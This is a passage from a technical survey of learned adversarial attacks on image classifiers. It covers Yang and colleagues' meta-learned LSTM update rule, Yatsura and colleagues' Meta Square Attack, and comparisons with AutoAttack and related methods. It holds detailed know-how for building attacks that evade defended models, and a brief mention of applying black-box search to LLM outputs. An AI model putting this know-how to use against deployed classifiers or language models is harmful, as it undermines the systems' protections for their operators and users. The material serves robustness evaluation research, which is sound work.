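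| CIFAR-10, generative classifier | 85.76 | 90.04 |

MGAA improved the results on all seven. Extra computation does not fully explain the improvement, since MGAA with ten iterations took about as long as TI-DIM with 40 and still had higher success rates overall.

The adversarially trained targets are a limited test of unseen defenses, because the source collections also contained adversarially trained models. Their defenses were probably weak too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, which has full access to the model, while an attack with no access fooled this GoogLeNet 98.76% of the time at the same budget. The k-winners-take-all network, the generative classifier and the randomized defense are better tests of unseen defenses, but TI-DIM alone already succeeded against them at least 85% of the time, so MGAA had little room to improve.

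## A recurrent optimizer trained for unseen defenses, 2021

Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA), by Yang and colleagues, also divides its procedure into meta-train and meta-test steps, but uses them to train a small recurrent network. At each step of this white-box attack, MAMA computes the gradient of the defended classifier's loss, and the network turns it into the next change to the image. Xiong and Hsieh had trained a network of this kind together with a single classifier. Yang and colleagues wanted to train one on a few defenses and then use it, unchanged, to evaluate others.

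### The update rule

The attack keeps PGD's step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$ and lets the network choose the direction:

$$[g_t, h_{t+1}] = m_\phi\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y),\, h_t\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}(x_t + \alpha g_t).$$

PGD moves a pixel by a full step or not at all, but the recurrent optimizer can move some pixels less than others, or take smaller steps late in the run.

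The network $m_\phi$ is an LSTM with two layers, applied to each pixel value separately with shared weights. Each layer keeps a cell $c$, which stores information over many steps, and an output $v$. For an input $u_t$, a layer computes

$$c_{t+1} = r_t\,c_t + i_t \tanh(W u_t + U v_t + b), \qquad v_{t+1} = o_t \tanh(c_{t+1}).$$

The layer computes three gates from $u_t$ and $v_t$, each between 0 and 1. The gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old cell to keep, $i_t$ how much new information to add, and $o_t$ how much of the cell to output. The first layer receives the gradient, the second receives the first layer's output, and the second layer's output determines $g_t$. When $r_t$ is close to 1, the cell can accumulate gradients over many steps. Xiong and Hsieh's simpler network passes its whole memory through a tanh at every step, which makes older information harder to keep.

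### Training past the projection

Training unrolls the attack and adjusts $\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss along the run. The projection gets in the way of this. Its derivative is 1 for a pixel inside the budget and 0 for a pixel that it has just clipped. If one ignores the effect of each step on later gradients, the influence of an early output on the final value of the same pixel is

$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial g_t} = \alpha \prod_{s=t}^{T-1} \Pi'(x_s + \alpha g_s).$$

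A single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, a pixel that the network keeps pushing upward at full strength reaches the edge of the ball after four steps, and the projection clips it at the fifth. From then on, backpropagation assigns no influence to any of the first five outputs, even though the first four moved the pixel to the edge. Successful attacks push many pixels to the edge, so the network would lose much of its training signal.

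Yang and colleagues avoid this with a straight-through gradient. The attack still clips the image in the forward pass, but the backward pass sets $\Pi' = 1$, as if the projection changed nothing. This biases the training gradient, because the network is still rewarded for pushing a pixel outward when the pixel is already at the edge and cannot move further. However, it also lets the network learn from the steps that brought the pixel to the edge.

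A penalty in the training objective keeps the learned updates near those of PGD. Schematically, with $D$ as a measure of distance and $\lambda$ as a weight, the network maximizes

$$\sum_{t}\Big[L(f(x_{t+1}), y) - \lambda\, D\big(g_t,\ \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)\Big].$$

An untrained network outputs more or less arbitrary directions, and the penalty steers it toward PGD, which already works. The penalty probably also makes the attack more reliable against unfamiliar defenses, since a rule close to PGD should at worst do about as well as PGD. But it limits how much the learned attack can differ from PGD, which makes large gains less likely.

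### Three defenses for training and one for testing

Yang and colleagues call the version trained this way BMA. It uses the same kind of network as MAMA but does not split the training defenses. Its training does not reward an update rule for working on unseen defenses, so BMA can learn a rule that works only on its training models.

MAMA trains on four defenses and divides them into three for meta-train and one for meta-test. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ be the classifier losses that the attack reaches on the two groups. As in model-agnostic meta-learning, training first takes a trial step,

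$$\phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\phi),$$

and then uses the trial weights $\phi'$ to attack the fourth defense. The result counts toward the real update of $\phi$. The signs are positive because the attacker wants high losses.

A first-order approximation shows what this encourages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\phi') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\phi) + \beta\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\phi)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\phi).$$

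The second term is large if the weight changes that help against the three meta-train defenses also help against the fourth. Suppose the network has only two weights. On the meta-train defenses, the loss rises at rates of 3 and 1 as the two weights increase, while on the held-out defense the rates are −1 and 1. A trial step with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, which improves the attack on the meta-train defenses but changes the held-out loss by about $-0.3 + 0.1 = -0.2$, making the attack worse there. Training with the split discourages such steps and favors weights for which the two gradients point in similar directions.

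The study covers only adversarially trained models, so the split can train the network to ignore differences between them but doesn't expose it to other kinds of defense.

### Diversified starting points

MAMA's strongest results come from combining the learned rule with output diversified initialization (ODI), a hand-designed way to choose starting points. Attackers often run PGD several times from different random points in the ball and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Antoniou and colleagues point out that random pixel noise may barely change the classifier's output, so the runs can start from nearly the same output and end with similar results.

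ODI spreads the starting points out by their effect on the logits $z(x)$. It draws a weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects them in a vector $w$, and repeats the following step a few times:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_0)}\Big(x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\mathsf T} z(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $\eta$ is a step size. If $w$ has 0.9 for "cat" and −0.8 for "ship", these steps raise the cat score and lower the ship score. The next restart draws a new $w$, which might raise the truck score and lower the bird score. After these steps, the main attack begins with either PGD or the learned rule.

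Comparing MAMA with the same ODI attack without the learned rule shows how much the rule helps. A lead over AutoAttack could also come from differences in losses, starting points and number of steps.

### Results on twelve defenses

Yang and colleagues attacked 12 defended CIFAR-10 models, including the four used to train MAMA. The table covers the other eight and gives the range of MAMA's lead over each alternative. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points correspond to one image.

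| Compared with | Robust accuracy lower by | Additional images broken |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.04 to 0.40 points | 4 to 40 |
| ODI without the learned rule | 0.05 to 0.18 points | 5 to 18 |

MAMA was stronger than both alternatives on all eight defenses. On the defense where it led AutoAttack by 0.40 points, the learned rule contributed at most 0.18, so the ODI attack without it was already at least 0.22 points ahead. On the defense where the lead was smallest, 0.04 points, the rule contributed at least 0.05, so the ODI attack without it would have been slightly behind AutoAttack.

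If one attack breaks 40 more images than another, it must break at least 40 that the other missed, and possibly more, since each attack can succeed on images where the other fails. MAMA therefore found failures that one run of AutoAttack missed, though on most of these models AutoAttack had already broken several thousand images.

Yang and colleagues present these gains as consistent, and the results support this. If the learned rule made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, the probability of it winning all eight would be $1/2^8$, or about 0.4%. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they share one optimizer and one set of test images, but results also varied little between runs. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain even a gain as small as five images.

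The gain is smaller in a 20-step test of the update rule. Yang and colleagues trained several BMA optimizers and ran them on defenses not used in that training. One was Pre-Training, which starts adversarial training from a network already trained on a larger dataset. PGD left it with 56.77% robust accuracy, the best BMA optimizer left 56.84%, and MAMA left 56.74%. Compared with PGD, the best BMA optimizer broke seven fewer images and MAMA broke three more. On FastAT, which trains on one-step adversarial examples, PGD and MAMA both left 46.69%.

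MAMA beat BMA by ten images on Pre-Training, which suggests that the split helped with transfer as intended. But most of that gain only made up for what the plain learned rule had lost relative to PGD. The figures for PGD and for the transferred optimizers come from separate tables, so small differences in setup could account for a gap of three images. For these two defenses, there is no clear sign that the learned rule is a better short attack than PGD.

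### Gains from hand-designed changes

Results from Antoniou and colleagues help to judge the size of these gains. They attacked five of the same defenses with 100 steps of PGD, starting from the unmodified image and using a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget. They tried the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses separately, and also switched from one to the next during a single run. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

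| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, best single loss | PGD, three losses in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with unlabeled data (Carmon) | 62.09 | 61.74 | 60.86 | 59.97 |
| Pre-Training (Hendrycks) | 57.38 | 57.23 | 56.61 | 55.35 |
| YOPO (Zhang) | 46.28 | 46.15 | 46.28 | 45.32 |
| TRADES | 55.47 | 55.28 | 54.21 | 53.41 |
| HYDRA (Sehwag) | 59.86 | 59.60 | 58.41 | 57.61 |

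The first two columns isolate the effect of the optimizer. With the same loss, Auto-PGD, which has momentum and an adaptive step size, lowered robust accuracy by 0.13 to 0.35 points. MAMA lowered it by 0.05 to 0.18 points more than ODI, a difference of the same order. Alternating the losses lowered robust accuracy by 0.80 to 1.26 points compared with the best single loss, even though the update was a plain sign step.

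Alternating between losses helps only when they differ enough. Switching between the Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses, which have similar formulas, changed almost nothing. Alternating either one with cross-entropy made the attack clearly stronger. Antoniou and colleagues' analysis suggests that changing the loss makes the attack visit points farther apart, so it searches more of the ball.

Other simple changes had effects about as large as the learned rule's. With one of the tested step-size schedules, running the attack from five starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy on these defenses by another 0.07 to 0.18 points, depending on which of the three losses was used. With a single run, replacing the fixed step size with one that falls smoothly from twice the perturbation budget to zero lowered it by 0.15 to 0.25 points. Part of the advantage of a learned rule over fixed-step PGD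 may come from the same effect, if the rule can shrink its steps.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to MAMA, which had to improve on an ODI attack about as strong as AutoAttack. The last few adversarial examples are harder to find, so a gain of 0.1 points over that attack can matter more than the same gain over plain PGD. A learned update rule can also be combined with a better loss or starting point. Yang and colleagues designed theirs to work inside different attacks, and one could train it on alternating losses.

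Later work on newer defenses again found that the loss mattered more than a change of optimizer. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared the sign step with Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. On one CIFAR-10 model, the sign step reduced robust accuracy to 70.65% with cross-entropy and to 67.72% with the most effective loss. Adam was weaker by about one to four points with all eight attacks tested. This suggests keeping a learned update rule close to the sign step, since other rules can do worse.

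Hand-designed rules can also use memory. Antoniou and colleagues' survey mentions Auto Conjugate Gradient, which combines gradients from earlier steps using a fixed formula and beat Auto-PGD on a large set of robust models. Such a method has one of the main advantages of a recurrent network but needs no training.

### Computational cost

Yang and colleagues also argue that their attack needs little computation. Each step of the learned rule takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, the same as a PGD step, and the LSTM adds little to this because it is small compared with a modern classifier. Unlike the perturbation generators that Baluja and Fischer trained, the learned rule does not need retraining for each new target, so one training run can serve many evaluations.

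AutoAttack is expensive by comparison, mainly on images that it fails to break. Such an image goes through 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 900 with the DLR loss, 900 of FAB, and 5,000 queries of Square Attack:

$$100 + 900 + 900 + 5{,}000 = 6{,}900.$$

Almost three quarters of these are Square Attack queries, which use only forward passes. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) counted the actual passes on defended CIFAR-10 models. On the largest model from a defense called ULAT, AutoAttack used 51.2 million forward passes and 12.9 million backward passes, and 65.88% of the images survived. The estimate above gives 45.5 million forward and 12.5 million backward passes for the surviving images alone, which is most of each total.

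Counting only forward passes therefore understates the computation a gradient-based attack uses. The paper's own attack, A³, used 4.49 million forward and 2.20 million backward passes on the same model. It used 11.4 times fewer forward passes than AutoAttack but 5.9 times fewer backward passes, and about 9.6 times fewer in total. The same caution applies to forward-pass comparisons between MAMA and AutoAttack.

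A³ is also a strong competitor to a learned update rule. It starts from ODI but chooses the direction $w$ using perturbations that have already caused misclassification. On the ULAT model, it reduced robust accuracy to 65.78%, 0.10 points below AutoAttack's result. On four other models, it was 0.06 to 0.10 points below. MAMA was tested on different models, so the two methods' leads over AutoAttack are not directly comparable. Still, a few months after MAMA, adapting the starting points without a trained network was enough to slightly outperform AutoAttack with about a tenth of the computation.

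### When the gradient is zero

Since all 12 defenses use adversarial training, the experiments do not show how MAMA behaves when a defense masks its gradients. No experiment is needed to work out what happens if an overconfident classifier or a step function in the defense makes the gradient exactly zero at every pixel.

The network applies the same weights to every pixel value and starts every memory at the same $h_0$. At the first step, every pixel $j$ has a gradient of zero, so

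$$[g_{0,j},\, h_{1,j}] = m_\phi(0, h_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $j$, so all pixels receive the same output and end up with the same memory. If the gradient is still zero at the next step, the pixels again have identical inputs and outputs. While the gradient stays at zero, the attack can only brighten or darken the whole image uniformly, apart from clipping at the edges of the allowed range, and the sequence of outputs is the same for every image and defense.

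How far the image drifts depends on the bias terms. In a single-layer LSTM with one unit, gates fixed at 0.5, no recurrent weights inside the tanh, and a bias of 0.2, the first step stores $0.5 \times \tanh(0.2) = 0.099$ in the cell and outputs $0.5 \times \tanh(0.099) = 0.049$. At the second step the cell rises to 0.148 and the output to 0.073, and later outputs approach 0.097. With a step size of 2 brightness levels, every pixel is about 3.7 levels brighter after 20 updates. Without biases, as in Xiong and Hsieh's network, the image would not change.

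A uniform shift of a few brightness steps will rarely fool a classifier, because it explores only one direction when the attacker could change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values independently. The drift might by chance carry the image to a point where the gradient is no longer zero, and the rule could then continue normally. PGD would not move the image without a random start, but with one it has a similar chance of landing at a useful point.

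ODI can solve part of the problem because it follows the gradient of the logits, which can be nonzero even when the cross-entropy is flat. If a classifier is merely overconfident, the first few ODI steps may move the image to a point where the cross-entropy has a useful slope again. But if the defense contains a step function with a derivative of zero, the gradient of the logits is also zero, and ODI cannot move the image.

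Yang and colleagues also used a baseline in which a convolutional network receives the gradient and outputs the update. Unlike a coordinate-wise rule, this network can combine information from neighboring pixels. But zero gradients would cause nearly the same failure, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Given only zeros, the network outputs the same value at every position except near the borders, where padding can change the result. It could still output a different change for each pixel only if it also received the image, as Jiang and colleagues' attackers do. It would then have to rely on patterns learned in training, much like a perturbation generator.

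Some masked gradients are nonzero. A randomized defense returns noisy gradients that may be right on average, and an LSTM with a long memory might handle them better than the sign step does. Other defenses return gradients that consistently point in unhelpful directions, and a rule that learned to rely on gradients on adversarially trained models would probably follow them.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses built on a variety of ideas that MAMA's test set lacks. The defenses' developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. MAMA does not contradict this conclusion, because it automates only the update rule and leaves the choice of gradient to a person.

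### Use since 2021

No independent replication of MAMA appears to have been published by 2026. An April 2024 copy of the dblp bibliography lists the paper by Yang and colleagues only as a preprint. The appendices link to code for the defenses but not for the learned optimizer, so anyone checking the gain of 5 to 18 images would have to retrain the network. A failed replication would be hard to interpret, because a minor difference in training could erase such a small gain.

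Comparisons of attacks in the following years mostly left out learned optimizers. Antoniou and colleagues' 2022 survey of optimizers for PGD covers the sign step, momentum, Adam, Auto-PGD and Auto Conjugate Gradient, but no learned optimizer. AutoAttack has remained in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks.

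That study ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images for each model. At that sample size, a gain of 0.18 points would mean the attack succeeds on about two more images, and a gain of 0.05 points would mean one more in about half of evaluations. Most users have little reason to add a trained component for gains this small, since others can already reproduce the test without one.

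## A learned search distribution for random-search attacks, 2021

MAMA and the other learned update rules need gradients from the model under attack, and a defense can mask those gradients. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, needs only the model's output scores, but its random changes follow a distribution set by hand. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained two small networks to adjust that distribution during the attack, and called the result Meta Square Attack.

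### Square Attack

The original method, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019), starts from a perturbation of random vertical stripes and repeats four steps:

1. It reads the side length of a square from a schedule.
2. It draws a position at random from all those where the square fits inside the image.
3. It draws one of eight colors, each a combination of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in the red, green and blue channels.
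4. It replaces the perturbation inside the square with that color and queries the model.

If $\delta_t$ is the current perturbation and $\delta'$ is the proposed one, the attack continues from

$$\delta_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\delta' & \text{if } L(f(x+\delta'), y) > L(f(x+\delta_t), y),\\ \delta_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The colors always use the full perturbation budget because the strongest perturbations usually lie at its limit. The square shape exploits convolutional networks' particular vulnerability to square patterns, according to *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025).

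The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, so it settles the coarse pattern before the details. In the original schedule, the first square covers a fraction $p_0$ of the pixels, 0.3 by default. The area then halves when the attack has used 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of its queries. Croce and Hein chose a different schedule for AutoAttack. It starts at 0.8 and spaces the halvings as if the attack had 10,000 queries, although it stops at 5,000. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, the two schedules give these approximate widths in a run of 5,000 queries:

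| Queries used | Original schedule | AutoAttack's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 100 | 6 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 500 | 4 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 1,000 | 3 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 4,000 | 1 pixel | 4 pixels |

The original schedule also depends on the planned length of the attack. In a 500-query attack, it shrinks the squares to single pixels after 400 queries, while AutoAttack's schedule is still using 10-pixel squares at the end. Andriushchenko and colleagues also recommended different starting sizes for different tasks, such as 0.05 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.01 for targeted ones. Neither schedule adjusts to the attack's progress on a particular image.

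### Choosing size and color

Meta Square Attack keeps the stripes, the random positions and the rule for accepting changes. One network sets the size of each square and another sets its color. Each network has two hidden layers of ten units and about 150 weights.

The size network has two inputs. The first encodes the number of queries so far as $\log_2(t/T + 1)$, with $T$ fixed at 5,000. The second tracks how often recent squares have raised the loss:

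$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25}, \qquad R_0 = 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence of old results fades. Dividing by 0.25 scales the input so that a value of 1 corresponds to a success rate of one square in four.

After 1,000 queries, the first input is $\log_2(1.2) \approx 0.26$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the success input was 1. If the latest square failed, the new value is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If it succeeded, the new value is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$. The network turns the two inputs into a single number $s'$, and the attack converts this into a width:

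$$s = 1 + (s_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s'}}.$$

With a maximum width of 32 and an assumed output of −1.6, the fraction is 0.168 and the width is $1 + 31 \times 0.168 = 6.2$, which the attack rounds down to 6 pixels.

The color network computes a score for each of the eight colors from that color's recent success rate and the same time input. The scores determine the probability of drawing each color. Yatsura and colleagues set a minimum probability for each so that the attack keeps trying all eight.

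The only information either network has about the classifier is which squares raised the loss. Neither receives the image, the gradient or the classifier's outputs. This limits what they can learn, but it also lets them run unchanged on other classifiers and on images of other sizes.

### Training for the next query

The finished attack is black-box, but Yatsura and colleagues trained it with full access to one source model, a ResNet18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD. They ran the attack on 1,000 images for 1,000 queries each and trained both networks by backpropagating through the classifier.

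Two parts of Square Attack have no useful derivative. A width must be a whole number of pixels, so a tiny change in the network's output usually changes nothing. During training, the attack therefore uses squares of fractional width. A square of width 4.6 has a solid core of 3 × 3 pixels and a faint border. Pixels along the sides of the border receive 80% of the new color and keep 20% of the old, while corner pixels receive 64% of the new one. The total coverage is

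$$9 + 12 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.64 = 21.16 = 4.6^2.$$

The color is also a discrete choice, so Yatsura and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each color's score and picks the color with the highest total. The attack uses the single chosen color, but backpropagation treats the choice as a smooth mixture of all eight, which gives the color network a gradient.

The training objective is the average improvement per query,

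$$\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t} \max\big\{0,\; L(f(x+\delta'_{t+1}), y) - L(f(x+\delta_t), y)\big\},$$

where $T'$ is the number of queries in the training run and $\delta'_{t+1}$ is the perturbation with the next square added. A full gradient would have to pass through up to 1,000 steps and as many accept-or-reject decisions. It would be very noisy and might vanish or explode. Yatsura and colleagues instead treated $\delta_t$ as a constant at every step. The size and color of a square then receive credit only for the immediate change in loss, not for their effect on later queries.

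This greedy shortcut makes it practical to train on long attacks, because backpropagation covers only one step at a time and each run supplies hundreds of training signals. However, the step that raises the loss most immediately can lead to a lower final loss. Suppose a large square would raise the loss by 0.30 but leave only 0.10 for later squares to gain, while a smaller one would raise it by 0.25 and leave 0.20. The greedy objective favors the large square, although the smaller one leads to a larger total increase (0.45 instead of 0.40).

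The objective also does not reward gaining information. Trying a neglected color can reveal that it works well on the current image, but training does not count this benefit because it comes later. The minimum color probability, which is set by hand, partly compensates for this. Squares that lower the loss contribute zero to both the objective and its gradient, so the networks learn only from squares that raise the loss.

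Yatsura and colleagues did not compare the shortcut with a version that looks further ahead. They did find that robust accuracy on the training images fell along with the training loss, which was close to its minimum after two of ten passes through the images. The whole training run takes

$$10 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10 \text{ million}$$

gradient evaluations, as many as 100-step PGD on 100,000 images. After that, the attack needs no gradients at all.

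### Results on defended CIFAR-10 models

The main test covered 16 defended CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each model and number of queries, the next table compares Meta Square Attack with the better of the two hand-set schedules. The figures are percentage-point reductions in robust accuracy. Each attack ran on 1,000 images not used in training, so one image corresponds to 0.1 points.

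| Queries | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The 5.6% in the paper's introduction is the largest gain at 500 queries. At 5,000 queries, the average gain is about four images in a thousand. Results for five of the models show the same pattern. The last column gives the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench. All figures are percentages.

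| Defense | Hand-set, 500 queries | Learned, 500 queries | Hand-set, 5,000 queries | Learned, 5,000 queries | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAT (Wong) | 69.5 | 63.9 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 43.21 |
| MMA training (Ding) | 66.6 | 62.2 | 54.9 | 54.1 | 41.44 |
| TRADES | 70.8 | 66.8 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 53.08 |
| Training with unlabeled data (Carmon) | 78.0 | 74.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 59.53 |
| Larger adversarially trained model (Gowal) | 80.0 | 76.9 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 62.76 |

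The learned attack is most useful when queries are scarce. With 500 queries, it came within 0.8 points of the better hand-set schedule with 1,000 queries on all 16 models, so it needed roughly half as many queries for similar results at that stage. The decline at 5,000 queries may be partly because the networks trained on runs of only 1,000. Their time input never exceeded 0.26 in training but reaches 1 at 5,000 queries, so they extrapolate for most of a long run. A random search also has fewer easy failures left to find after thousands of queries, whichever schedule it follows.

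AutoAttack runs Square Attack for 5,000 queries with its own schedule. The average gain over that schedule is larger, at 2.1 points, but switching to the original hand-set schedule provides about 1.7 of those points without any training.

### Square size and color separately

Yatsura and colleagues also tested the learned sizes with colors drawn uniformly. At 500 queries, the learned sizes accounted for nearly all of the gain. On Gowal and colleagues' model, the learned sizes lowered robust accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding the color network did not change that result.

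At 5,000 queries, the learned sizes no longer help. With uniform colors, they left robust accuracy 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than the original schedule did on 13 of the 16 models. The small overall gain at this query count therefore comes mainly from the learned colors. On Gowal and colleagues' model, the original schedule with learned colors lowered robust accuracy to 67.2%, the same as the full Meta Square Attack.

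With the learned search, squares shrink over time, as in the hand-set schedules, but more slowly when many of them succeed. This makes sense because frequent success means coarse changes are still improving the perturbation. In attacks on a model by Ding and colleagues, the color network drew black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. It drew blue and yellow at about the uniform rate and the other four colors less often. Someone could write both patterns into a hand-designed attack.

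In an artificial test, Yatsura and colleagues gave squares up to a target width a 40% chance of success and wider squares a 10% chance, then changed the target over time. The size network followed the target reasonably well, even for patterns unlike those in its training. This is good evidence that it responds to success rates and has not just memorized one schedule.

### Other datasets and the 20% claim

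The networks also worked on datasets they were not trained on. On two defended CIFAR-100 models, they gained 3.5 and 4.9 points over the better hand-set schedule at 500 queries, but only 0.1 and 0.4 points at 5,000. On two defended ImageNet models, they gained between 1.2 and 2.3 points at all four query limits. The ImageNet averages had standard errors of around one point, so the individual gains are uncertain, although the learned attack was ahead in all eight comparisons.

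The ImageNet results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. On Salman and colleagues' defended ResNet-18, Meta Square Attack with 500 queries left 43.3% robust accuracy, compared with 50.6% for the original schedule and 45.2% for AutoAttack's schedule. Its advantage was 7.3 percentage points over the original schedule but 1.9 over AutoAttack's.

The abstract claims improvements of up to 20%, but no result on a defended model is close to that. Gaps that large appear only in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers, where some are larger. The next table gives the percentage of all images that the classifier initially got right and the attack then failed to move to the target class, with a perturbation budget of 0.05.

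| Classifier | Square Attack, 1,000 queries | Learned, 1,000 queries | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Learned, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1 | 52.0 | 34.4 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | 72.2 | 45.2 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Inception v3 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 59.8 | 49.5 |

These are large gains in a setting the networks had not trained on. Yatsura and colleagues compared the networks only with the original schedule at its recommended starting size for targeted attacks, so another hand-set schedule might have closed part of the gap. In untargeted attacks on the same classifiers, both methods broke nearly every image by 5,000 queries. On Inception v3 the original did slightly better, leaving 1.0% of images unbroken compared with 1.3%.

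Yatsura and colleagues also tested the attack with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of on the change to each pixel value. They trained a new size network for this test and kept the color network. They describe the improvement as about 3%. The improvement over the better hand-set schedule was 0.3 to 1.1 points at 500 queries and 1.3 to 2.1 points at 5,000. The advantage grew with the number of queries in this test, so it need not disappear in long attacks.

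### Masked gradients

Square Attack can work under gradient masking because it compares the loss at two separate points and doesn't use the gradient. With a budget of 8/255, changing a square from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ moves each pixel value by 16 brightness steps. Thermometer encoding with ten levels has a jump every 25.5 steps, and the derivative is zero everywhere else. If pixel values are evenly spread, a 16-step change crosses a jump for about 63% of them, so the loss still changes.

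Meta Square Attack should share this property, since its networks need gradients only from the source model. Its tests do not show how much the learned distribution helps on models with masked gradients, because Yatsura and colleagues did not include k-winners-take-all, thermometer encoding or any other defense known for masking. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the results show no sign of masking in them. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack alone came within two points of AutoAttack, whereas on the 16 CIFAR-10 models, Meta Square Attack with 5,000 queries left robust accuracy 3.5 to 12.7 points above the RobustBench figure.

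Meta Square Attack never reduced accuracy below the RobustBench figure on any of the 25 defended models, including those for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Euclidean budgets. This is expected, since the RobustBench figures come from much stronger evaluations that include gradient-based attacks. Meta Square Attack could still have broken some images that every attack in AutoAttack missed, but the published totals would not show this. Checking would require running it on the images that survive AutoAttack, which Yatsura and colleagues did not report doing.

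*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defense aimed specifically at attacks that rely on output scores. Rescaling the logits changes the loss but not the predicted label. If the scaling factor varies between queries, a random search may accept a useless square or reject a good one. These errors would probably also distort Meta Square Attack's success rates. Yatsura and colleagues themselves suggest a simpler countermeasure, rejecting a series of inputs that differ only slightly from each other.

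### Later tests and extensions

Researchers have kept using Square Attack, mostly with hand-set distributions. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, ran it with a fixed starting size of 0.05. The code for Meta Square Attack is public, but no independent test of it appears to have been published by 2026.

Changes to other parts of the search have improved attacks at least as much. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), a meta-learned generator supplied Square Attack's starting point and cut the average number of queries on one CIFAR-10 model from 227 to 67. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaced the squares with superpixels, compact regions of similar color, and changed the search procedure. At 1,000 queries, this hand-designed attack succeeded on 2.10% more images than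 the best of four older attacks, averaged over 19 ImageNet models.

Oe and colleagues did not run Meta Square Attack, but both attacks were tested on two of the same models with the same perturbation budget. On Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18, the superpixel attack left 38.0% robust accuracy after 1,000 queries, compared with 41.7% for Meta Square Attack. On Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50, the figures were 48.2% and 50.8%. These results are not enough to tell which attack is stronger, because the two groups also got different results for the original Square Attack. After 1,000 queries on the ResNet-18, it left 41.3% in Oe and colleagues' experiments but 48.1% in those of Yatsura and colleagues. That difference must come partly from the images or the implementation, and it is larger than the gain either group reported on that model at 1,000 queries.

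The accept-or-reject rule also works without output scores. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) keeps Square Attack's proposals but uses a binary comparison to decide whether to accept each one. Meta Square Attack's networks could in principle also run in this setting, because the only feedback they use is whether proposals succeed or fail.

The closest recent work is a scheduler for sparse attacks, which try to change as few pixel values as possible. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image that already fools the model and restores groups of values to their originals, using only the predicted label to check that the image still fools the model. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the size of the groups and their testing order, based on recent successes and the remaining queries. On CIFAR-10, 61% of targeted attacks succeeded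 while changing at most 1% of the values, compared with 25% for an older evolutionary method. The network was using its inputs, since hiding or shuffling them made the attack significantly worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the main gains to this scheduling and to regrouping the remaining values after every decision.

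## Image attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to schedule the tests in an otherwise hand-designed attack. In other work, the trained agent controls the perturbation itself. Some researchers train one agent over thousands of images, so that what it learns from one image is kept in its weights for the next. Others use the same mathematics but start a new agent for each image, which is closer to an ordinary black-box search.

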